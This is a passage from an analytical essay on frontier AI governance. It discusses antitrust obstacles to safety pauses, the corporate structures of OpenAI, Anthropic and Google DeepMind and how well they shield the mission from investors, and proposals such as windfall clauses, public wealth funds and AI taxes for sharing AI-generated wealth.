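A safety justification for the pause might fail even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous structures. The Supreme Court rejected this because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about AI, since a catastrophe would mostly harm people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers have to consider what it would owe if the court disagreed. Successful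 plaintiffs receive three times their damages, so customers who proved losses of $1 billion would be owed $3 billion. State attorneys general can also sue even if federal officials decide not to.

This uncertainty may discourage even much milder cooperation. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that fear of antitrust scrutiny can deter joint safety testing and information sharing even when they are clearly beneficial. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission have opened a public inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and could use it to say which safety agreements they would tolerate.

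Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption from the law a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption, but he wants a narrow route for safety agreements, with conditions that stop companies from using it to hide ordinary collusion.

Competition law doesn't explain all the hesitation, though. Any company may slow down, accept evaluators or lengthen its waiting period without consulting a rival. Anthropic, for example, could lawfully have adopted a waiting period of 60 days instead of 14.

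### Who should set the pace

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the companies decide at all. Karpf, who studies politics and the internet, thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that his concern comes second to his commercial ambitions, since he wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. Karpf also argues that every part of the September plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company can revise its commitments once they get in its way. Anthropic's 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy makes the last point hard to dismiss.

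Karpf's best argument is about the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to have those supervisors and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who earned much less than the equally skilled people beside them at Anthropic would eventually apply for jobs there. If they earned as much, the money would probably come from people invested in Anthropic's success. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before it collapsed in a fraud scandal.

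METR, the main candidate for this work, has been more independent than the comparison suggests. Its review of Anthropic's risk report gave the company's safeguards little credit, though Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Good people can make a voluntary arrangement like this work for a while, but it is weakest when a company has something serious to hide.

The law could require pacing, and Amodei now says it should. In his November essay, he asked Congress to require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set a waiting period, and let the government block the training, internal use or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. Such a law would bind every US developer and largely remove the antitrust problem, since obeying a statute isn't a conspiracy. It would also give evaluators some legal backing.

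Karpf might answer that Anthropic has always favoured rules that suit it, but some of Amodei's proposals would constrain his own company too. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with federal rules to protect developers from being sued. It would still be unwise to let him write the bill. Officials would have to decide which models are too dangerous without a settled way to measure the risk, and a company that supplies most of the evidence could influence them heavily. Lifland accepts that these decisions will be contested, but thinks this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

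Congress could still fail to act. Felstead wrote in June that nothing suggested such a law was imminent, and the September accord referred only vaguely to future "laws or regulations".

A US law also couldn't bind developers in China. Amodei thinks the US has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions, and that export controls on chips can help preserve it. Lifland believes making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and would therefore require an agreement with China. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

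## Whether company structures protect the mission from investors

A developer that slows down loses money, and someone has to be able to accept that without being fired. This is difficult in an ordinary company, because investors elect the directors and the directors appoint the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to reduce investors' influence. OpenAI at first limited what its investors could earn, and in both companies a body that doesn't answer to investors chooses most or all of the directors.

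### Alphabet, the ordinary company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which Lévesque classes as a traditional for-profit corporation. Alphabet's directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the public has no legal right to enforce DeepMind's mission. The directors still have a lot of freedom, because US courts rarely overturn business decisions made in good faith. Alphabet could, for example, delay a model for safety reasons and argue that this protects its long-term value. The directors would find it much harder to defend a sacrifice that they openly said would never benefit shareholders.

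Outside shareholders can't easily replace Alphabet's board either, because its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, still hold just over half the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Founder control therefore doesn't set Anthropic apart from an ordinary technology company.

The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's managers had spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks. Google had owned the lab since 2014 and had little reason to give up control. A lab has the most bargaining power before it takes an investor's money, which is when OpenAI and Anthropic designed their structures.

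### How OpenAI's capped profit worked

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and the nonprofit stayed in charge when its business began to raise capital. A chart in *Public Benefit and Private Profit* (2025) shows that the nonprofit's board controlled a wholly owned management company, which controlled the company in which employees and investors held their stakes. Investors had a claim on the profits but didn't elect the directors.

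The 2019 structure also capped that claim, at 100 times the original investment for the first round of investors. OpenAI expected to set lower multiples in later rounds. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive at most $1 billion, and anything above that went to the nonprofit:

| Value of the stake without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $200 million | $0 |
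| $1 billion | $1 billion | $0 |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| $50 billion | $1 billion | $49 billion |

OpenAI's cap on investor returns made no difference unless a stake grew more than 100-fold, which almost no start-up achieves, so it mattered mainly if AGI made the company extraordinarily profitable. The cap also did little to reduce the pressure to race, because an investor far below it wants growth as much as any other investor does.

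*Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) lists three features that distinguished OpenAI from a conventional start-up: caps on investors' profits, the nonprofit's undisputed control, and a legal framework that required managers to put safety before profit. In late 2024, OpenAI announced plans that would have affected all three. Critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. The final version kept the nonprofit in control but removed the caps.

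### What the public gave up in 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation (PBC). Investors now own ordinary shares with no limit on their returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*). It also holds a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI called this extra equity significant but didn't publish an amount.

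To see what the Foundation gained and lost, suppose that under the old structure investors could have received at most $1 trillion in total (an invented figure), with everything above that going to the nonprofit. This example ignores the warrant and any new shares.

| OpenAI's eventual value | Nonprofit's part with caps | Nonprofit's part with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | $0 | $0.13 trillion |
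| $1 trillion | $0 | $0.26 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $20 trillion | $19 trillion | $5.2 trillion |

The nonprofit gets the same amount under both structures if OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion ($1 trillion / 0.74). It gets more from its shares if OpenAI is worth less than that, and would have gotten more under the caps if OpenAI is worth more. If OpenAI became worth $20 trillion, removing the caps would have moved $13.8 trillion from the nonprofit to private investors.

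I find no easy answer, on OpenAI's own terms, to the argument that removing its profit caps took value from the public. The caps would have benefited the public in exactly the future the company says it is trying to create.

The warrant would return part of the money, but only after the share price rose tenfold from a level that valued the company at about $500 billion.

The argument for removing the caps is that OpenAI would have been worth less with them. SoftBank had reserved the right to halve a $40 billion funding round if the company didn't restructure by the end of 2025, and OpenAI has raised far larger sums since. In the example, the nonprofit's 26% stake in a $5 trillion company is worth $1.3 trillion. With the caps, OpenAI would have had to reach a value of $2.3 trillion for the nonprofit to do as well. The public is therefore better off if removing the caps more than doubled the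 company's eventual value.

That is possible, because a developer without enough chips quickly loses customers. But OpenAI had already raised billions from Microsoft under the caps, and it could have offered new investors higher caps instead of removing them. Nobody can know how much it would have raised on those terms.

### What PBC status requires

OpenAI's business and Anthropic are now both Delaware public benefit corporations. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter.

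Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of others affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter, but it doesn't specify how much weight each should get. The law protects a director who turns down a $1 billion contract on safety grounds as well as one who accepts it, as long as the decision was informed, free of conflicts of interest and not wholly unreasonable. PBC status therefore allows directors to be careful but puts little pressure on them to do so.

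Only shareholders can sue over how the company balances profit against public benefit, and they need to own at least 2% of it. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is $25 billion, so hardly anyone besides the Foundation and the largest investors qualifies. At Anthropic, which is now listed, thousands of people probably qualify. People harmed by an AI system can't bring this kind of case unless they own shares, and shareholders usually have more reason to complain about too little profit than about too little public benefit.

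PBC status isn't permanent either, because the board and the holders of a majority of the voting shares can remove it unless the company's charter sets a stricter requirement.

Delaware's benefit corporation law may fit OpenAI especially badly. Andrew Muchin Goldblatt's *The Inverted Benefit Corporation* argues, in an abstract carried by LexBlog, that Delaware wrote the statute for businesses that want to add a public purpose. OpenAI was a charity that used the same form to make profit legitimate. Goldblatt thinks the resulting structure creates real friction but "fires on the wrong triggers".

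### Who can stop OpenAI

The stronger protections come from the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in the states where OpenAI has its headquarters and its legal home. They agreed not to oppose the restructuring if the company met certain conditions:

- The Foundation appoints every director of the business and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the directors of the business may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' returns.
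- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a model's release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

The second condition goes well beyond ordinary PBC law because it removes directors' duty to balance interests where profit and safety are most likely to conflict. Its effect depends largely on what counts as a safety question. Directors could treat a decision to build data centres faster as purely commercial, even though it affects how soon dangerous models arrive.

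A special class of stock would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its entire 26%, according to Bracy (2026) in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. New investors can therefore dilute the Foundation's financial stake but not its control. Bracy, who had campaigned for California to step in, thinks this arrangement also raises questions for the US securities regulator.

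These powers offer weaker protection because many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business they are supposed to supervise. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in charity tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. But with so many shared directors, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

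OpenAI has two partial answers to this. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who joined that board in September 2026, attends meetings of the commercial board as an observer without a vote. But the chief executive or someone he designates normally decides whether a model is safe enough to release, after advice from an internal group, so the safety committee has to notice a problem and intervene.

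OpenAI's board has used its strongest power once, on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. Investors had no vote on any of this, but that may not matter much. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* argues that structures like OpenAI's reallocate formal control but do little about the informal influence of investors, founders and large technology partners.

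Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's first donors, sued the company, alleging that it had abandoned its original mission. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk on May 18, 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The two attorneys general remain the outsiders with the clearest power to hold OpenAI to its promises.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic had no charity to protect and chose its structure freely. It thought public benefit corporation status wasn't enough, because the law lets directors consider the public's interests without making them accountable to the public. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust as Anthropic's main innovation.

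The trust owns a single share with no claim on profits. Its only important right is to elect and remove a majority of Anthropic's directors, currently four of seven. The trust has room for five trustees, who serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic says they hold no equity in the company and don't share in its profits. In October 2026 the four serving trustees were Neil Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

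Trustees don't vote on whether to release a model. If they thought a release was reckless, they would have to persuade their four directors to stop it, or replace those directors with others who would. That could work for a dispute lasting months, but it looks slow for a decision that management makes in a week. Kevin Frazier, who studies AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen any explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on such questions.

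The trust has also not always had the board majority it was entitled to elect. loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, worked out who had elected each director before the share sale. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, and investors with preferred shares had elected Yasmin Razavi. The trust had elected Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, but its fourth seat had been empty since May. For at least four months, if the trust's three directors had voted together against the other three, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie as chief executive.

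The share sale then changed who fills the other three seats. The seven co-founders jointly own a company that holds one special share, which carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of every director whom the trust doesn't choose. The investors' former seat now depends on the founders' vote. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains some unusual details:

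- The share carries no right to profits, and issuing new stock can't dilute it.
- If most of the founders can't agree on how to vote, the share's votes follow the split among public shareholders.
- The share disappears once fewer than three founders have remained in the holding company for 90 days.

Unlike Alphabet's founders, Anthropic's founders don't have to keep their shares to keep their votes. Each of the seven owns about 240 million ordinary shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. A safety decision that lowered Anthropic's value by $100 billion would cost them about $10 billion on paper, or about $2 billion once they had given away the 80% of their shares that they have pledged. With a smaller stake, the people in control lose less money by being cautious, but they also lose less when they make mistakes.

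### How Anthropic could overrule its trust

A body that can sack directors offers little protection if investors can easily abolish it. Anthropic originally allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The company called this a failsafe, but Fried and Reiter (2026) call it a "kill switch" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, and note that Anthropic hadn't published the full details.

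Outsiders could not check all the rules governing the trust. loops found nothing in the September 2026 charter that would let shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shareholders. Any provision for overriding the trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which wasn't public in early October. The charter also referred to an unpublished voting agreement that might restrict which directors the trust could choose. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had earlier pointed out that the trust agreement's terms could leave the trust weak in practice, even if nobody who wrote them meant to sabotage it.

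Since the listing, different people seem to hold the power to overrule the trust. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as giving that power to the founders acting together with employees, whose class of stock votes only on certain matters. He expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely, and the trust to take over if enough of them leave.

If he is right, the trust protects the mission much better from outside investors than from the founders. If the trustees tried to dismiss a reckless chief executive, the executive and his co-founders could appeal to the staff. OpenAI's employees sided with their chief executive in 2023, and Anthropic's might do the same. Employees also receive part of their pay in shares. Fried and Reiter cite a prediction in a *Harvard Law Review* note that such employees will care more about profit than about a company's social mission.

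Anthropic's staff may be an exception, since many joined because of its safety practices. Frazier called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals", and relying on the founders and employees is the same kind of gamble. Mowshowitz says the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

### Whether structure has changed conduct

Lévesque's *Public Good or Private Gain?* compares these structures with what the companies did. The AI Now Institute, a research group often critical of large technology companies, published it in November 2026. The study draws on differences between the legal forms of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and on changes in those forms over time. If structure mattered a lot, a conventional corporation, a capped-profit company and a PBC with a trust should behave differently when money and mission conflict.

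Lévesque finds that company structures don't protect the mission from investors. The companies have different structures, but all need huge amounts of capital, and all end up "resolving any tensions in favor of financial interest". *Coming Soon* (Lévesque, 2026), an announcement of the study, concludes that structure alone doesn't force companies to live up to their missions, and that share sales make the financial pressure worse.

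The weaker claim, that structure alone isn't enough, seems right. OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control when the company failed to deliver the computing power it had promised its safety team, and Anthropic's trust was in place when the company withdrew its promise to pause training. But the word "any" is too strong. Anthropic gave up a very large customer rather than allow some military uses of Claude, and it postponed pretraining by six weeks, less than two weeks after the study appeared.

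However, those decisions are hard to credit to the trust. Anthropic's founders announced and defended them, and there is no public sign that the trustees had to insist. The founders might have made the same choices in an ordinary company they controlled.

Comparing three companies can't show how much structure matters. Alphabet differs from the other two in its legal form, but it also has large profits of its own. OpenAI can be compared before and after 2025, but its models, rivals and costs changed at the same time. The best test would be a case in which a trust or foundation overruled executives on safety and the decision lasted, but no such case is publicly known.

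### The complaint from investors' side

Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, worries that these structures may work too well. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Put Prophets Before Profits* (Fried, 2026), a July article in the Wall Street Journal, he objects that "mission" directors may own little or no stock, don't answer to investors, and can sacrifice investors' profits for the benefit of humanity. He thinks this arrangement endangers investors, especially at OpenAI, and may not help humanity either.

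The longer argument, in Fried and Reiter's paper, rests on the case of Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought the ice-cream company in 2000, it accepted an independent board that chose its own members and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. For about two decades they settled their disputes privately. In July 2021 the board announced, against Unilever's wishes, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several US states followed, and Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value. In 2022 Unilever gave the licensee everything it needed to keep selling the ice cream permanently. The board's decision had harmed investors and led to the opposite of what the directors wanted.

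Fried and Reiter see the same pattern in Altman's dismissal, which nearly destroyed OpenAI and ended with the directors leaving. Some of the most safety-minded researchers later left to start potential competitors. Most critics expect mission directors to give in to investors. Fried and Reiter accept that risk but add that people who answer to nobody may act rashly and achieve nothing.

Two cases are weak evidence for a general rule, and OpenAI's is disputed. An independent review found that Altman was dismissed because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, so the case may not be good evidence of how directors behave when they act on safety grounds. Ben & Jerry's, the other case, went 20 years without a public crisis.

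The point about accountability is harder to rebut. Making directors accountable to investors would defeat the purpose of the structure, but they could be accountable to someone else. OpenAI's Foundation is at least partly accountable to two attorneys general. Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and no public official supervises them in a comparable way.

Fried and Reiter also doubt that mission directors at one or two companies would help society much, because other companies would take whatever profitable opportunities they refused. A single careful firm faces the same problem in the race models. A structure that makes Anthropic safer doesn't slow its rivals unless they copy it or lawmakers require something similar.

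### What a public listing changes

Lévesque expects Anthropic's listing to weaken its incentives to put the mission first, but also sees some advantages. A listed company has to disclose much more. Before the S-1, outsiders couldn't have known the size of Anthropic's computing commitments or how its founders' votes would work. A listed company also risks lawsuits if it misleads investors, and its shareholders can organise campaigns.

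Those campaigns will have little formal power at Anthropic. Public shareholders together hold at most 49.9% of the vote, and the S-1 warns that they generally can't affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". The founders can therefore outvote both activists who want more caution and funds that want faster profits.

Defenders of founder control consider that a fair tradeoff for protection from short-term shareholders. Investors in other technology companies have often accepted it. Lichtenberg cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the US in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Since 1980, technology companies with multiple classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with one class trailed by 2.4 points. This suggests that investors will buy shares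 without much say in how the company is run. It doesn't show that founder control causes success, because founders of the most promising companies can demand more control.

Anthropic may need more capital from investors to meet its computing commitments, and they will provide it only while they expect to make money. Investors can't outvote the founders, but they can decline to buy more stock or offer a lower price for it. A lower share price would also reduce the value of employees' pay, and if Mowshowitz has read the S-1 correctly, the founders need those employees' votes to overrule the trust.

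## Whether pledges, public funds or taxes can share the wealth

Protecting a developer's mission from investors doesn't give the public any money. If owners receive most of the gains from AGI, other people will share in them only if companies give some away or governments take a part through ownership or taxes. The proposals differ in how much money they would move, who would get it, and who could later cancel them.

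### The windfall clause

In 2020 the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the windfall clause in a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. A company that signs one makes a binding promise to give away a set share of its profits if they become extraordinarily large. In the report's example schedule, the company gives away nothing from profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part of its profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

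Suppose that world output is $120 trillion a year and a company makes a profit of $2 trillion:

| Part of the profit | Rate | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|
| First $120 billion | 0% | $0 |
| $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion |
| $1.2 trillion to $2 trillion | 20% | $160 billion |

The company would owe about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profit. That comes to about $21 a year for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. A company that kept up Nvidia's late-2025 profits for a full year would owe only $76 million.

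A developer can easily afford to sign this clause while it is still competing, because it pays nothing until it has become one of the most profitable companies in history. Signing is also cheapest before anyone expects such profits. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of earning $2 trillion in some future year, the clause has an expected cost of $1.7 billion for that year. At a 50% chance, the expected cost is $85 billion, and investors will probably object.

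No frontier developer is publicly known to have signed a windfall clause, a commitment to give away a share of any extremely large profits. OpenAI's profit caps had a similar purpose, but the company removed them when they made it harder to raise money. A windfall clause would need to be harder to undo, for example by giving an independent charity the right to sue for the money.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged

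Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), announced eight days before it filed its S-1. The fund might donate to charities or give money directly to "specific populations". Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion when it listed, and 5% of that is about $87 billion, or a single payment of around $11 for each person alive. The fund's 847 million shares were worth less, $70 billion at the offer price of $83, partly because Anthropic calculated the 5% before it issued new stock.

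Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with the S-1, explains that the board may add up to 2% of the company to the fund each time the share price rises 50% above the previous milestone. The first three milestones are therefore about $125, $187 and $280. To reach a milestone, the price has to close above it on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days.

A tenfold rise would pass five milestones and could take the fund to roughly 15%, ignoring dilution. If Anthropic were then worth $17.5 trillion, the fund would hold about $2.6 trillion, or $316 per person. But every increase is at the board's discretion. If the board added nothing, the fund would hold 5%, or $105 per person at that valuation. Under the windfall clause, the share a company gives away also rises as it gets richer, but the increase is mandatory.

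So far, no one outside Anthropic has a right to any of this money. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic is in effect holding its own shares, and its accounts treat them as if nobody held them. Until the board approves a governance structure, the board decides who gets paid, and it can sell or transfer the shares. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, which gives the trustees some indirect influence. The announcement said the gift was subject to stockholder approval, but the S-1 reported that Anthropic had already contributed the shares, with no mention of a vote.

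The founders' pledge is larger than the fund. Fortune (2026) described it as a promise to donate 80% of their wealth, while the announcement refers to 80% of their equity. Their shares were worth about $139 billion at the offer price, so 80% is about $112 billion. About half of Anthropic's employees have also pledged shares, which the company matches. Anthropic says these commitments total roughly 20% of the company. That is unusually large, but most of it is private donations, and the donors will presumably choose the causes.

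The OpenAI Foundation said in October 2025 that it would initially commit $25 billion to curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. That is about 8% of the November 2026 value of its 26% stake in OpenAI. A Financial Times report reposted by Awesome Capital (2026) described the Foundation in June as having more than $200 billion in "largely undisbursed funds". Most of this wealth is OpenAI stock, so the Foundation has to sell shares or borrow against them before it can spend much.

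Spending $25 billion on research could do more good than dividing it among the world's population, which would give each person only about $3. A cure for a common disease could help hundreds of millions of people, including many who never receive a payment, and so could research that makes AI safer. Cash is better for replacing lost wages, since people can spend it on whatever they need.

### Whether a competing company can afford to give

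A competing developer can give away shares much more easily than cash. At the offer price, Anthropic's gift was worth almost exactly as much as the $70.7 billion in commitments that fall due in the year after September 2026. Because the gift was in shares, it used none of the money Anthropic needs for chips. A cash gift of that size would have required the company to find the same sum again.

Other shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares represents a smaller part of the company. If the fund eventually distributes its 5%, each remaining share should be worth about 5% less than it would have been, and Anthropic would have to sell about 5% more shares to raise the same amount. A rival that gives nothing has a small advantage, but probably not a decisive one. If a company gave away half of itself, it would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount, and few investors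 would choose it over a rival.

Competing developers therefore seem able to make small voluntary gifts, and large ones that depend on a windfall. Competition makes a large unconditional gift very difficult unless every developer has to make one.

### A public stake in every developer

OpenAI's April 2026 paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age*, proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would give every citizen, including those who own no shares, a stake in economic growth from AI. On the paper's web page, OpenAI calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". By June it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing applicants for research grants of up to $100,000.

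In July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) valued the stake using the $852 billion valuation from OpenAI's March funding round. At the November valuation of $1.25 trillion, the stake would be worth $62.5 billion, or about $184 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If a fund paid out 5% of this each year, the annual payment would be about $9 per person.

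Altman wants every leading US developer to contribute the same percentage, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. This would remove the advantage of giving nothing, at least among American companies. The proposal is modeled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend.

Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) reported that the offer was still at a very early stage. In October, Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026), writing for the Associated Press, found that AI companies still hadn't settled how their plans to share wealth would work, how transparent they would be or who would choose the beneficiaries. President Trump has expressed interest in a public stake, and in February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund. But no such fund exists, and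 Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that an executive order can't create one.

### The Sanders bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a far more ambitious plan, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), in the US Senate on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax of 50% on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's office estimated the value of that stock and said that a 5% annual dividend could pay every American more than $1,000:

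$7 trillion × 5% / 340 million = about $1,030 a year

Frontier developers would supply only a small part of the $7 trillion. Half of OpenAI and half of Anthropic were together worth about $1.5 trillion in November, so most of the money would have to come from chip makers, cloud providers and other large technology companies. According to Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity*, the bill covers companies with more than $200 million in receipts from AI data centres, computing infrastructure, AI services or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business would have to separate their AI operations within 90 days.

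The fund may also have trouble paying people a dividend, because fast-growing companies often don't pay dividends to their shareholders, and Mowshowitz says Anthropic won't. The fund would have to sell shares to pay people, or use its votes to make companies pay out money that they would otherwise spend on chips. If it sold 5% of its shares every year and their price didn't rise, the fund would lose half its value in about 14 years. If the price rose 5% a year faster than inflation, the fund could keep up the payments indefinitely.

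Sanders also wants the public to have a say in how companies use AI. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would vote the public's shares and could block decisions it thought would hurt Americans. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Bill Summary* lists worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency among the commission's goals. These goals can easily conflict, and the commissioners would have to decide how to resolve the conflicts.

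The bill had no listed cosponsors when The Center Square reported on it the day after its introduction. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, although the general idea of a public fund has supporters in both parties and in the industry.

At the values used so far, the proposals compare as follows:

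| Proposal | Value | Equal share | Who could cancel or change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall clause at a $2 trillion profit | $171 billion a year | $21 a year per person alive | The company, if the contract allows it |
| Anthropic's fund | $70 billion | $8 once per person alive | Anthropic's board |
| Anthropic founders' pledge | $112 billion | $13 once per person alive | The founders |
| OpenAI Foundation's commitment | $25 billion | $3 once per person alive | The Foundation's board |
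| 5% of OpenAI | $62.5 billion | $184 once per American | Depends on the agreement |
| Sanders's fund | $7 trillion | $1,030 a year per American | Congress |

The stakes would be worth much more if AGI made these companies more profitable. At current values, though, even Sanders's dividend would replace only about 2% of a $50,000 salary. The blog post *OpenAI wants to give us 5% of its success* argues that a 5% fund either depends on hype or is far too small to cover the damage from AI. On these figures, the fund would be too small if AI put many people out of work while the companies stayed near their current value.

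A law is harder to cancel than a board's promise, but it isn't permanent. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut that year's dividend from the state's Permanent Fund roughly in half to help balance the budget. The fund survived, but collective ownership didn't guarantee residents a payment.

### How high taxes would have to be

Governments can tax wealth that no company has offered to give away. In the earlier example of a country whose income triples to 300, total wages fall from 60 to 30 and the owners of capital receive 270. A tax of about 11% on capital income (30/270), paid out to workers, would bring their total income back to 60.

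It would take a much higher tax to keep inequality from rising. Suppose that people earn nothing from work and that capital income is as unequal as US wealth is today, with a Gini coefficient of 0.75. If the government takes a share t of that income and pays everyone the same amount, every gap between two people's incomes shrinks by t, so

Gini coefficient = 0.75 × (1 − t)

With a 5% tax, the coefficient is 0.71. Lowering it to 0.42, the current level for US incomes before redistribution, would take a 44% tax or a public fund that owned 44% of all capital. So preventing a large rise in inequality would be expensive, although keeping workers from becoming poorer could be fairly cheap if AGI makes the economy much richer.

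Both calculations assume that people invest as much as before and that nobody hides income. They also apply to all capital, not only to shares in AI companies. A 50% stake in those companies alone would do less than the formula suggests if most capital income went to owners of other assets.

### Which taxes still work as automation spreads

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) compares policies at different stages of automation. In its framework, production needs both physical capital and cognitive work, which people or AI can do. As long as some essential work requires people, human labour remains scarce and keeps a substantial share of income. Once AI can do all essential work, chips, robots and other machines become the scarce input, because software can be copied. Growth then depends on how many of these machines exist, and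 their owners receive nearly all the income.

A tax on using AI, such as a charge on each token, can therefore work well at first but eventually stops mattering. Its early effect may even be greater than that of a capital tax, because very few people own AI companies. The table shows what Growiec and colleagues expect if the government divides the revenue equally among everyone:

| What the government taxes | Some essential work still needs people | AI can do all essential work |
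|---|---|---|
| Use of AI | Reduces inequality at first, then fades | Little lasting effect |
| Computing hardware, robots and other capital | Reduces inequality | Reduces inequality |
| Land and energy | Smaller or less certain reduction | Smaller or less certain reduction |
| Consumption | Smaller or less certain reduction | Smaller or less certain reduction |

The result for a tax on AI use depends on software becoming abundant. Growiec and colleagues leave market power out of their framework, but a company with a lasting monopoly on the best model could keep charging a lot for it. In that case, a tax on AI services would still raise plenty of money.

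Consumption taxes could help during the transition because they discourage investment less than capital taxes do. They would fail if AI systems eventually used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. Owners cannot move land abroad to avoid a tax on it, but land and other natural resources bring in only a small part of income today.

A basic income's effect on inequality depends heavily on who pays for it. Growiec and colleagues prefer either a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income, or "universal basic capital", in which everyone owns part of the capital. People couldn't sell their stakes, because if they could, those who needed money would sell to those who didn't, and ownership would become concentrated again. Payments would grow automatically with the capital stock, and owners would have less to gain by lobbying to reduce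 them.

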